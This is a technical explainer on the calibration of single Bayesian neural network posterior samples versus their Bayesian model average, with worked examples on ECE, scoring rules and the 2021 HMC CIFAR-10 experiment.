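# Calibration of Single Posterior Samples and of Their Bayesian Model Average

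## Posterior samples, model averages and calibration

A Bayesian neural network is a probability distribution over neural networks that share one architecture but differ in their weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. Each network drawn from the distribution is an ordinary classifier, which assigns a probability to each class an image might belong to. A user can also draw many networks and average their probabilities. A single network and the average can differ sharply in how well their predicted probabilities match how often they are right.

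Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, plotted the probability that each of 100 sampled networks gave to the correct class of photographs from the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. On some photographs, every network gave the correct class a probability near 1. On others, some networks gave it nearly 1, some gave it nearly 0, and the rest fell in between. Suppose one such photograph shows a cat, and 60 networks give "cat" a probability of 0.99 while the other 40 give "dog" 0.99 and "cat" 0.01. Those 40 assign high probability to a wrong answer, but the average of all 100 gives "cat" only about 0.6. Izmailov and colleagues describe many of the sampled networks as overconfident and their average as well calibrated. Understanding how both can be true requires knowing what the networks are samples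 of and what calibration means.

### The posterior and its average

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ before any data come in. A common choice for neural networks is a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$. For a classifier it is normally the product, over all training examples, of the probability given to the correct label. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

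$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator makes the total probability equal to one. Nobody can compute it for a network with millions of weights (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*), but sampling methods can work without it. A posterior sample is one complete set of weights drawn from $p(w \mid D)$, which defines one ordinary network. Weights that fit the training data well and have a reasonable prior probability come up more often.

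For a new input $x$, the Bayesian prediction uses every possible setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability. This is the Bayesian model average, an integral that in practice becomes a sum over $S$ posterior samples:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s), \qquad w_s \sim p(w \mid D)$$

For each class, the average is the sum of the $S$ probabilities divided by $S$. No extra factor for each sample's posterior probability is necessary, because more probable weights already appear more often among the draws.

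Averaging the weights instead of the probabilities would give a different predictor, and often a bad one. Suppose a toy network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs the probability $1/(1+e^{-abx})$. At $x = 1$ the weights $(2, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$ both give 0.98, and so does the average of the two probabilities. The average of the two weight settings is $(0, 0)$, which gives 0.5 for every input. Real networks have a lot of this redundancy, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. When Izmailov and colleagues mapped the posterior on a plane through three of their samples, the samples lay in seemingly separate regions of high probability, with poorer networks between them. Averaging logits, the scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities, also gives a different predictor. If two networks have logits of 6 and −2 for "yes" on a yes-or-no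 question, their "yes" probabilities are 0.998 and 0.12. The mean probability is 0.56, but the mean logit, 2, corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

Drawing the samples is the hard part. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior probability. The algorithm gives the particle a random push and follows its slide in many small steps, using the slope of the log posterior to update the momentum and the momentum to update the position. At the end of the slide, it accepts or rejects the new position using a rule that corrects for the error from taking finite steps. The next sample is the new position if accepted and the old weights if not, and the next slide starts from there. Users discard the early samples, called the burn-in, because they still depend on where the particle began. In the long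 run the samples follow the exact posterior, but for modern networks a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

A deep ensemble is similar to a Bayesian model average but takes less computation. A developer trains the same network several times from different random starts and averages the networks' predicted probabilities. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that this approximates the Bayesian average because different starts usually lead to different good solutions, although the networks need not be draws from the posterior.

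### Calibration over a population of cases

The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the predictor gives to the class it ranks first. A predictor is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of correct answers equals that confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, to take the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 should be correct. With $\hat{Y}$ for the top-ranked class, $\hat{P}$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the true class, the condition is

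$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

A predictor is overconfident at a given confidence level if its accuracy there is lower than its confidence, and underconfident if its accuracy is higher. The same predictor can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others.

The probability in this condition is taken over a population of cases, so a predictor may be calibrated on one population and badly miscalibrated on another. If a calibrated predictor gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.99, about ten of them will be wrong. A predictor that got none wrong would be underconfident at that level. The 40 networks that labelled the cat a dog may therefore be overconfident or perfectly calibrated, and telling which requires counting each network's errors over many images.

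On a finite test set, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. A calibrated predictor produces points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one produces points below it. The diagram does not display how many cases each bin holds. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes that into account by weighting the gap in each bin $B_m$ by the bin's share of the $n$ cases:

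$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose that a predictor labels 100 images and that all its confidences fall into three bins:

| Confidence bin | Images | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
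| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The ECE is 0.09. Mean confidence over all the images is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.79, so the predictor is overconfident overall. This can't be inferred from the ECE alone, because ECE ignores the sign of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy. The middle bin is underconfident but still adds to the total.

Single networks trained in the ordinary way are often overconfident, but not always, so their calibration has to be measured in each case. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than a small older one on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, but that its average confidence was well above its accuracy. A 2021 comparison, described in *VOLTA* (2026), found that some newer architectures were both accurate and well calibrated.

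### What the bins hide

ECE depends on the bins. Merging the two upper bins of the table gives one bin of 90 images with a mean confidence of 0.883 and an accuracy of 0.833. The ECE drops from 0.09 to 0.06 although no prediction has changed, because overconfidence in one group of images now cancels underconfidence in the other. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, sampling noise aside, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They also showed that for any fixed set of bins, the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one image classifier they recalibrated, the measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

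Very fine bins instead make the estimate noisy. In a bin of ten cases with confidence 0.8, the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated predictor typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.13, and because the formula takes absolute values, every such deviation adds to the apparent miscalibration. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the same trade-off for predictions of continuous quantities, where it limits how many bins are useful for a given test set.

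No estimator removes the difficulty entirely. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) consider the two-class case and a version of ECE that squares the gaps. They state that if the predictor's outputs cover a range around 0.5, any estimator that assumes nothing about the data has a worst-case bias of at least 0.125, however large the test set. They propose a measure without bins. It sorts the cases by stated probability, subtracts the stated probability from the outcome (0 or 1) for each, multiplies the differences of neighbouring cases and averages the products. For a calibrated predictor, the products average out to zero. Where the predictor errs consistently in one direction, neighbouring differences tend to share a sign and the average is positive. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and on a large test set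 it comes close to it unless the miscalibration varies sharply between nearby probabilities.

The effect of bin choice on ECE varies in practice. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that ECE differed by up to about 13 percent of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because the confidences clustered on a few round numbers. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), by contrast, the ranking of methods stayed the same from 20 to 50 bins. A large gap in ECE between two predictors, measured with the same bins on the same images, is decent evidence that one is better calibrated, unlike a difference in the third decimal place.

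### The top class and all the classes

The usual form of ECE checks only the class the predictor ranks first, and it pools all classes together. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give an example with two equally common kinds of patient. The predictor assigns each kind a different disease, both with confidence 0.6. The first diagnosis is right 20 percent of the time, and the second is always right. Pooled accuracy is 0.6, so the predictor passes as calibrated, yet 0.6 is the wrong confidence for every patient. Gupta and Ramdas also found a milder form of this problem in a real network on CIFAR-10. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy nearly matched confidence, but accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one particular class and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

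The probabilities of lower-ranked classes can matter as well. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis of 50 percent for a benign tumour and 10 percent for an aggressive cancer, where the patient has good reason to care whether the 10 percent is accurate. Class-wise calibration covers such cases. It requires that, for every class $k$, a share $q$ of the inputs to which the predictor gives class $k$ probability $q$ belong to that class. Full calibration is stricter. It requires the class frequencies to match the whole list of probabilities among all inputs that receive the same list, and it implies the other two kinds. But according to Gupta and Ramdas, checking it becomes infeasible with as few as four or five classes, because the test cases are spread too thinly over the possible lists.

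Sources disagree on how the weaker notions of calibration relate. Valdenegro-Toro ranks class-wise calibration as strictly stronger than calibration of the top class. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, correctly hold that neither implies the other when there are three or more classes. For example, class-wise calibration pools all inputs on which a class has probability 0.4, whether the class ranks first or second, so errors in the two groups can cancel. This cannot happen above 0.5, because a class with more than half the probability always ranks first. Most published measurements cover only the top class, so a low ECE for a Bayesian average does not show whether its probabilities for the other classes are calibrated.

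### Calibrated but useless

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without using any information about the individual case. On a collection that is half dogs and half cats, a predictor that always answers 0.5 has no calibration error. With ten equally common classes, a predictor that always gives each class a probability of 0.1 is right a tenth of the time, which matches its stated probability. Wu and Gales note that the same holds for any predictor that always outputs the class frequencies. If one class makes up 95 percent of the cases, such a predictor looks confident because it always gives that class a probability of 0.95.

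Proper scoring rules prevent this. A scoring rule compares each stated distribution with the outcome and assigns it a score. The rule is proper if a predictor gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities $p_k$ and the outcome, $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better for both.

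A ten-class predictor that always assigns probability 0.1 to every class has an ECE of zero. A predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, always has confidence 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over the other classes has a worse ECE, 0.05, but a better mean log loss (0.57 against 2.30) and a better mean Brier score (0.19 against 0.90). The Brier score of a single prediction never exceeds 2, whereas the log loss has no upper limit. The log loss is 4.6 if the true class received a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 if it received 0.0001, so a few near-certain mistakes can dominate the log loss of a sampled network.

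Both scores split into a calibration part and a part that Valdenegro-Toro calls refinement, which is small when the predictor separates cases with different outcomes. A predictor that always answers 0.5 on dogs and cats has a calibration part of zero and the worst possible refinement for that collection. So an average may have a lower log loss than its members because its probabilities are better calibrated, because it separates the classes better, or both. The log loss alone does not distinguish these cases.

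## Measuring single samples on held-out CIFAR-10 images

Testing whether posterior samples are overconfident requires many test images and networks drawn from something close to the true posterior. Approximations that use less compute have errors that could create or hide overconfidence. In 2021 Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a modern image classifier, using an amount of compute that few groups could match, and their run is still the main evidence.

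### The 2021 experiment

The classifier was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that carry a signal past each block of layers. Izmailov and colleagues changed one component, replacing the usual batch normalization with filter response normalization. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside the network using statistics of all the images in the current batch. The probabilities for one image then depend on which other images are in the batch, so the likelihood of a single label is not well defined. Filter response normalization uses only the image itself.

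They also left out data augmentation (training on shifted or mirrored copies of the images). Bayes' rule counts every labelled example as separate evidence, but a mirrored copy adds hardly any. Omitting augmentation lowers accuracy, which is why the figures below are low compared with those of ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The training set was a random 40,960 of the 50,000 images, which divides evenly among the processors. The prior for every weight was a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/5, and the posterior temperature was 1, so the target was the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Izmailov and colleagues ran three HMC chains from different random starts. Each new sample took 70,248 small steps, and each step used the gradient over the whole training set. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, which gave 720 networks. The run took as much computation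 as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. The online post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* argues that the chains did not cover the posterior properly.

For comparison, Izmailov and colleagues used the same images to train a single network and a deep ensemble of 50 networks, all with the same architecture, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights using small batches of data. The single network classified 83.44 ± 1.14 percent of the test images correctly, the deep ensemble 88.49 ± 0.10 percent and the HMC average 89.64 ± 0.25 percent, where ± gives the standard deviation over three runs. These deviations are small enough that the order of the three is clear.

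The HMC figure is apparently a mean over the three chains, each averaged separately. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, loaded the published chains, pooled all three and obtained 90.68 percent. They also calculated log loss and ECE, and trained a deep ensemble of 50 networks with their own procedure:

| Predictor | Source | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
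|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | Izmailov and colleagues | 83.44% | – | – |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | Izmailov and colleagues | 88.49% | – | – |
| HMC average, chains taken separately | Izmailov and colleagues | 89.64% | – | – |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | Balabanov and colleagues | 88.82% | 0.339 | 0.028 |
| HMC average, three chains pooled | Balabanov and colleagues | 90.68% | 0.307 | 0.059 |

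The HMC average has a better log loss than the deep ensemble but twice its ECE. It evidently separates the classes well enough to make up for its poorer calibration.

### Eight photographs

The claim that single samples are overconfident rests mostly on the plots of 100 sampled networks, which cover only eight test images. Where the samples disagree, the probability of the correct class jumps between near 1 and near 0 from one sample in the chain to the next. Izmailov and colleagues present the plots as "some qualitative evidence" for their explanation that a wide prior on the weights favours confident networks.

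The plots are good evidence that the samples disagree, but much weaker evidence about calibration. They contain 800 probabilities and only eight labels, and even a perfectly calibrated network makes some confident mistakes. If it gave 8,000 of the 10,000 test images a confidence of 0.99, it would get about 80 of them wrong, ten times the number of images plotted. Izmailov and colleagues do not explain how they chose the images. If they chose ones on which the samples vary, the plots would overstate how common such variation is.

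The quantity in the plots also differs from confidence. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 may put the remaining 0.99 on one wrong class, so that its confidence is 0.99, or spread it evenly over the nine wrong classes, so that its confidence is only about 0.11. Both networks would produce the same point on the plot. The first case is more likely with a flexible classifier and a wide prior, but confirming it requires all ten probabilities.

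Izmailov and colleagues infer that, because some samples always give the correct class a high probability, the average is accurate and well calibrated. The premise does limit the average's worst mistakes. If 10 of 100 samples give the correct class a probability of at least 0.9, the average gives it at least 0.09, so the log loss on that image is at most about 2.4. A single sample's log loss has no such limit. But a minimum probability for the correct class does not make the average calibrated, and eight images are too few to show that it is.

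### An average that errs towards caution

Izmailov and colleagues measured the calibration of the average over the whole test set in a separate plot, which shows accuracy minus confidence at each level of confidence. A calibrated predictor would lie on the zero line. The single SGD network was heavily overconfident, consistent with Guo and colleagues' earlier findings on ordinary networks. The HMC average tended to be underconfident, as did the deep ensemble and the approximate Bayesian methods in the comparison, though the deep ensemble was closer to the zero line than HMC.

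A predictor's overall accuracy and mean confidence can't differ by more than its ECE, because gaps of opposite sign cancel in the overall difference but add up in the ECE. Balabanov and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.907 and an ECE of 0.059 for the HMC average, so its mean confidence must be at least 0.848. If the average is underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence is exactly 0.848, which implies about 1,520 errors in 10,000 images, compared with the 932 it makes.

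This average is therefore well calibrated only in comparison with a single network. Balabanov and colleagues judged the calibration curves of HMC and of several kinds of ensemble to be relatively poor. On CIFAR-100, the HMC average had an ECE of 0.131, which was better than their deep ensemble's 0.157 but still a large error. They also tuned an ensemble of networks with dropout, which switches off random units, to imitate the HMC results on CIFAR-10. The ensemble reproduced both the accuracy, at 90.82 percent, and the miscalibration, with an ECE of 0.057, which counts as a success for a method that aims to match the true posterior.

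### Single samples on the full test set

Izmailov and colleagues also directly compared single samples with their average on all the test images, as part of a check on whether the chains had settled down. They plotted accuracy, log-likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed) and ECE against the length of the burn-in. One curve shows individual HMC samples, and the other shows an average of 300 networks, 100 from each chain.

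The results appear as curves rather than in a table, so only rough values are possible. The axes have marks from 0.80 to 0.90 for accuracy, from −0.8 to −0.4 for log-likelihood and from 0.06 to 0.12 for ECE. The Bayesian model average has an accuracy of about 0.90 and an ECE of about 0.06, so it belongs at the favourable end of each scale. Burn-in length had only a weak effect, so the rest of each range must mostly reflect the single samples. This suggests that single samples have an accuracy a little above 0.80, a log-likelihood of perhaps −0.7 or −0.8 and an ECE of 0.10 or more.

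Single samples are therefore clearly worse calibrated than the average. Whether they are overconfident is a further question, since ECE has no sign and the networks could in principle be too cautious. The published numbers are enough to rule that out, by an argument in three steps:

1. The mean confidence of the HMC average is at least 0.848, as calculated above.
2. Averaging cannot raise mean confidence. On any image, the highest probability in the average is at most the mean of the samples' highest probabilities, as Wu and Gales point out. The mean confidence of the single samples is therefore also at least 0.848.
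3. Izmailov and colleagues state that individual HMC samples perform worse than SGD solutions, and their SGD network was right on 83.4 percent of the images. The typical sample's accuracy is thus below about 0.834.

For the typical sample, confidence exceeds accuracy by at least 1.4 percentage points, and probably by a good deal more. The gap can be no larger than the samples' own ECE, which is around 12 points if the curves were read correctly. So the samples are overconfident as a group, and the conclusion that Izmailov and colleagues drew from eight images is supported by better evidence. This does not show that every sample is overconfident, or at which confidence levels the overconfidence occurs.

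Averaging the samples lowered confidence, but it also raised accuracy by at least seven points, from below 83.4 percent to 90.7 percent. Even with confidence unchanged, that gain would have removed seven points of overconfidence.

### The full measurement

A complete test needs every sample's probabilities for all classes on every test image. For the three chains, there are $S = 720$ posterior samples, $N = 10{,}000$ images and $K = 10$ classes.

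1. Run each network on each image and store the results in an array $P$, where $P_{sik}$ is the probability that sample $s$ gives to class $k$ on image $i$. The array has 72 million entries and takes up less than 300 megabytes in ordinary single precision. Storing logarithms is safer, because a tiny probability that the computer rounds to zero makes the log loss infinite.

2. For each sample and image, record the confidence $c_{si} = \max_k P_{sik}$, and set $a_{si}$ to 1 if the top class is the true class $y_i$ and to 0 otherwise.

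3. For each sample, compute $\mathrm{ECE}_s$ from these values, and also the log loss $L_s$ and the signed gap $G_s$:

$$L_s = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P_{s\,i\,y_i}, \qquad G_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,(c_{si} - a_{si})$$

   A positive $G_s$ means that the sample is overconfident overall. Report the mean of each quantity over the samples, together with its spread.

4. Average the array over the samples to get $\bar{P}_{ik} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s P_{sik}$. Treat $\bar{P}$ as one more predictor and compute its ECE, log loss and signed gap, with the same bins and the same images.

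5. Plot the reliability curve of the average over the curves of the single samples, or over a band that contains most of them. Add a histogram of how many images fall in each bin.

6. For each image, compute the standard deviation over the samples of $P_{s\,i\,y_i}$, the probability of the true class. Also compute the share of samples that are wrong with a confidence above 0.9. Plot both for the whole test set.

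7. To find the margin of error, draw 10,000 images at random with replacement, repeat steps 3 and 4, and do this many times. Keep all 720 predictions for an image together in each draw, because they share one label and are not independent tests.

Step 6 extends the eight plots to the whole test set, so the choice of images can't affect the result. The second quantity in that step also shows whether a low probability for the true class comes with high confidence in a wrong one.

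*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) is a reasonable example to follow for the bins. It uses 15 bins of equal width and reports ECE alongside log loss and the Brier score. It also measures calibration with bins that hold equal numbers of images, class by class, and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov check, which needs no bins because it compares running totals of confidence and accuracy. With 10,000 images and a typical spread of confidences, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated network an ECE of about 0.005. This bias hardly matters beside a difference between 0.06 and 0.10, but averaging over 720 networks does not remove it, because chance raises every network's ECE.

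A small example shows the arithmetic. Three samples classify four images into two classes, and the table gives the probability of the true class:

| Image | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Every sample has a confidence of 0.90 on every image and gets three of the four right, so its ECE and signed gap are both 0.15. The average also gets three right. Its confidence is 0.90 on the first two images, where it is always right, and 0.63 on the last two, where it is right once. Its ECE is 0.117, only a little better than the samples' ECE. Its signed gap is just 0.017 because underconfidence on the first two images nearly cancels overconfidence on the last two. Log loss falls from 0.65 for the samples to 0.42 for the average. Four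 images are far too few to measure calibration, but the example shows why steps 3 and 4 include all three numbers. Judged by its signed gap alone, the average would look almost perfect, and most of the change from the samples would be missed if we looked only at ECE.

### The mean of the ECEs and the ECE of the mean

Step 3 gives the mean of 720 ECEs, while step 4 gives the ECE of one predictor, which averages the probabilities from all the networks. The mean ECE is the calibration error to expect from drawing one network from the posterior and using it for every image. The ECE from step 4 is the relevant measure for someone who plans to use the averaged predictor.

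A single sample's ECE and the average's ECE do not determine each other, because averaging changes which images share a bin. One sample's bin for confidence 0.9 holds partly different images from another's. The average may give some of these images a confidence of 0.9 and others 0.6. It may also rank a different class first, which can change whether the answer counts as correct. The errors in the average's bins are therefore not a mix of the errors in the samples' bins. Log loss needs no bins, and the average's log loss is never higher than the mean log loss of the samples, a guarantee that ECE lacks.

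Wu and Gales demonstrated this with simulated ensemble members that were perfectly calibrated by construction, so each had an ECE of zero. The average of their predictions still had an ECE above zero. Each member was calibrated over its own groups of cases, and because these groups differed between members, the average was not calibrated.

Experiments with trained networks are consistent with this. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports each metric both for the ensemble and as a mean over its members. One of its experiments applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant chosen on held-out data and is unrelated to posterior temperature. Scaling each member separately improved the members' calibration in some cases, such as with a wide residual network, but did not improve the ensemble's calibration.

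*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that averaging worsened calibration in deep ensembles that forecast the El Niño climate cycle. The single networks were already well calibrated for their top class, but averaging lowered their confidence and left the ensembles with a systematic bias. The paper concludes that this kind of averaging worsens ECE unless the members start out overconfident. Measuring only the ensembles' ECE could therefore have wrongly suggested that the single networks were poorly calibrated.

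A third quantity is sometimes mistaken for one of these two. A researcher could put all 7.2 million predictions of the 720 networks into one set of bins and compute a pooled ECE. This measures the calibration of predictions made by drawing a new network at random for every image. The pooled ECE never exceeds the mean of the networks' ECEs and can be much lower. If half the networks are overconfident by 0.05 in every bin, the other half are underconfident by 0.05, and both halves fill the bins equally, the mean of the ECEs is 0.05 but the pooled ECE is zero, so pooling would hide the miscalibration of every network.

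### Later work with the HMC samples

No re-analysis of the 2021 chains appears to report the mean of the ECEs or the signed gaps of single samples. Balabanov and colleagues used the chains as a reference standard for the average prediction. The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) used them to study correlations between weights and found that weights in the early layers varied mostly independently, while many in the middle layers were correlated.

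A NeurIPS competition also used HMC samples as its standard. According to the organisers' page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), entrants submitted predictions from methods that need less compute and were scored on how closely these matched HMC's predictions. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) is the published account. For CIFAR-10 the organisers required a network based on AlexNet, so those samples are not the ResNet-20 chains. The score also measured closeness to HMC rather than calibration, so an entry that perfectly matched an underconfident HMC average would win and be just as underconfident.

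More recent studies tend to compare averages with something other than a posterior sample. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared several kinds of four-member ensemble with one separately trained network. That baseline is sensible for choosing what to deploy, but it is a poor substitute for a posterior sample. The HMC samples in the 2021 experiment were less accurate than an SGD network, and a difference in accuracy alone changes how overconfident a network is. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) comes closer because it drew networks from an approximate posterior. It found that ECE fell steadily as more networks were averaged, with smaller gains later on. However, an approximate posterior may contain networks that are more or less confident than those of the exact one, so this result cannot replace a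 measurement on HMC samples.

The missing measurement would take little compute. The chains are public, and the seven steps need no further sampling or training. Running 720 networks on 10,000 images requires no gradients and 7.2 million image evaluations, about as many as 176 passes through the 40,960 training images.

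## How averaging lowers confidence

The HMC samples on CIFAR-10 were overconfident, while their average was underconfident. Part of this change is arithmetic and would occur with any set of classifiers, whether or not they came from a posterior. Suppose ten samples classify an image into one of two classes. Seven give the true class a probability of 0.99, and the other three give it 0.01. Every sample has a confidence of 0.99, because those three give the wrong class a probability of 0.99. The average gives the true class a probability of only $(7 \times 0.99 + 3 \times 0.01)/10 = 0.696$.

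### The confidence inequality

Let $p_{sk}$ be the probability that sample $s$ gives to class $k$ on some image, and let $\bar p_k$ be the mean of these probabilities over the $S$ samples. The average's confidence never exceeds the mean confidence of the samples:

$$\max_k \bar p_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \max_k p_{sk}$$

To prove this, let $k^*$ be the average's top class. No sample gives $k^*$ more probability than its own top class, so $p_{sk^*} \le \max_k p_{sk}$ for every $s$. Averaging both sides over the samples gives the inequality, since the mean of $p_{sk^*}$ is the average's confidence.

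The two sides are equal exactly when $k^*$ is a top class of every sample, ties included. Samples can therefore differ a lot in their probabilities without any loss of confidence. If one sample gives "cat" 0.99 and another gives it 0.61, their mean confidence is 0.80, and so is the average's. Confidence falls only when samples disagree about which class comes first, and the size of the fall is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Bigl(\max_k p_{sk} - p_{sk^*}\Bigr)$$

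In the example, the seven majority samples add nothing to this sum, and each of the other three adds $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. Averaging therefore lowers the confidence by $3 \times 0.98 / 10 = 0.294$, from 0.99 to 0.696.

The inequality holds on every image, so it also holds for the mean over any set of images. It doesn't depend on how accurate the samples are, but it does require averaging their probabilities rather than their logits. If two samples give "cat" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9999, their mean confidence is 0.80, but averaging their logits gives "cat" a probability of 0.992. An ensemble that averages logits can therefore be more confident than its members are on average.

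### Log loss and Brier score

Under two proper scoring rules, the average's score is no worse than the mean score of its samples, even though the average is less confident.

For the log loss this follows from Jensen's inequality: the value of a convex function at a mean is at most the mean of its values. Minus the logarithm is convex. Writing $q_s$ for the probability that sample $s$ gives to the true class, we get

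$$-\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s q_s\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \bigl(-\ln q_s\bigr)$$

with equality only if all the $q_s$ are the same. In the example, the majority samples have a log loss of 0.010 each and the dissenters 4.605 each, for a mean of 1.389. The average's log loss is $-\ln 0.696 = 0.362$. Almost all of the mean comes from the three dissenters, and averaging removes most of their penalty. The average still does worse on this image than any of the seven majority samples, because the inequality concerns the mean sample and not the best one.

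*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* uses the term "ambiguity" for the difference between the members' mean loss and the ensemble's loss. For the log loss, the ambiguity is the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the $q_s$. In the example, these means are 0.696 and 0.249, so the ambiguity is 1.03.

The Brier score permits an exact result. Let $y$ be 1 for the true class and let $\bar q$ be the mean of the $q_s$. Write each error $y - q_s$ as $(y - \bar q) + (\bar q - q_s)$, square it and take the mean over the samples. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero, which leaves

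$$(y - \bar q)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s (y - q_s)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s (q_s - \bar q)^2$$

The loss of the averaged prediction equals the mean loss of the samples minus the variance of their predictions. In the example, $0.294 - 0.202 = 0.092$. These figures are for the true class only. With two classes, the other class has errors of the same size, so the full Brier score is double, and averaging lowers it from 0.588 to 0.185. With more classes, the identity holds for each class, and the variances add.

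The variance does not depend on which class is correct. If the three dissenting samples had been right, the one-class Brier loss would have fallen from 0.686 to 0.484, again by 0.202, whereas log loss would have fallen by 2.04 instead of 1.03. A user can therefore compute how much averaging improves the Brier loss on unlabeled images.

Neither result guarantees better calibration: the average's ECE can be worse than its samples' even when both scores improve.

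### How much correction the samples need

The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, shows what averaging does to calibration overall. Let $\bar G$ be the average's signed gap, $G_s$ that of sample $s$, and $\bar\Delta$ the mean fall in confidence over the images. Let $A$ be the gain in accuracy, meaning the average's accuracy minus the mean accuracy of the samples. Then

$$\bar G \;=\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s G_s \;-\; \bar\Delta \;-\; A$$

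Samples that are overconfident by exactly $\bar\Delta + A$ produce an average with a signed gap of zero. If the samples are calibrated, the average is underconfident unless both corrections are zero or a loss of accuracy offsets the fall in confidence. For example, averaging reduces accuracy from 0.3 to 0 on images where seven samples are wrong and three are right.

Two hypothetical test sets of 3,000 images show how the result varies. In both, ten posterior samples each have a confidence of 0.99 on every image. All ten predict the same class on some images and split seven to three on the rest. The dissenting predictions are distributed so that all ten samples have the same accuracy.

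| | Overconfident samples | Calibrated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous images (correct) | 2,000 (1,980) | 2,900 (2,900) |
| Split images (majority correct) | 1,000 (700) | 100 (100) |
| Each sample's confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Each sample's accuracy | 0.853 | 0.99 |
| Each sample's ECE | 0.137 | 0 |
| Average's mean confidence | 0.892 | 0.980 |
| Average's accuracy | 0.893 | 1.00 |
| Average's ECE | 0.001 | 0.020 |

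On the first test set, averaging removes nearly all the miscalibration. On the second, the samples are perfectly calibrated but their average is underconfident, because its confidence is below 100% even though it makes no errors. The average is still the better predictor, both in accuracy and in log loss, which is 0.022 compared with 0.056 for each sample.

On the first test set, averaging lowers confidence by about the amount needed to correct the samples' overconfidence, because the majority is right on 70 percent of the split images and the average's confidence on them is 0.696. Averaging alone does not guarantee this match. There is reason to expect it when the networks are samples from a correct posterior, but not when they are an arbitrary collection.

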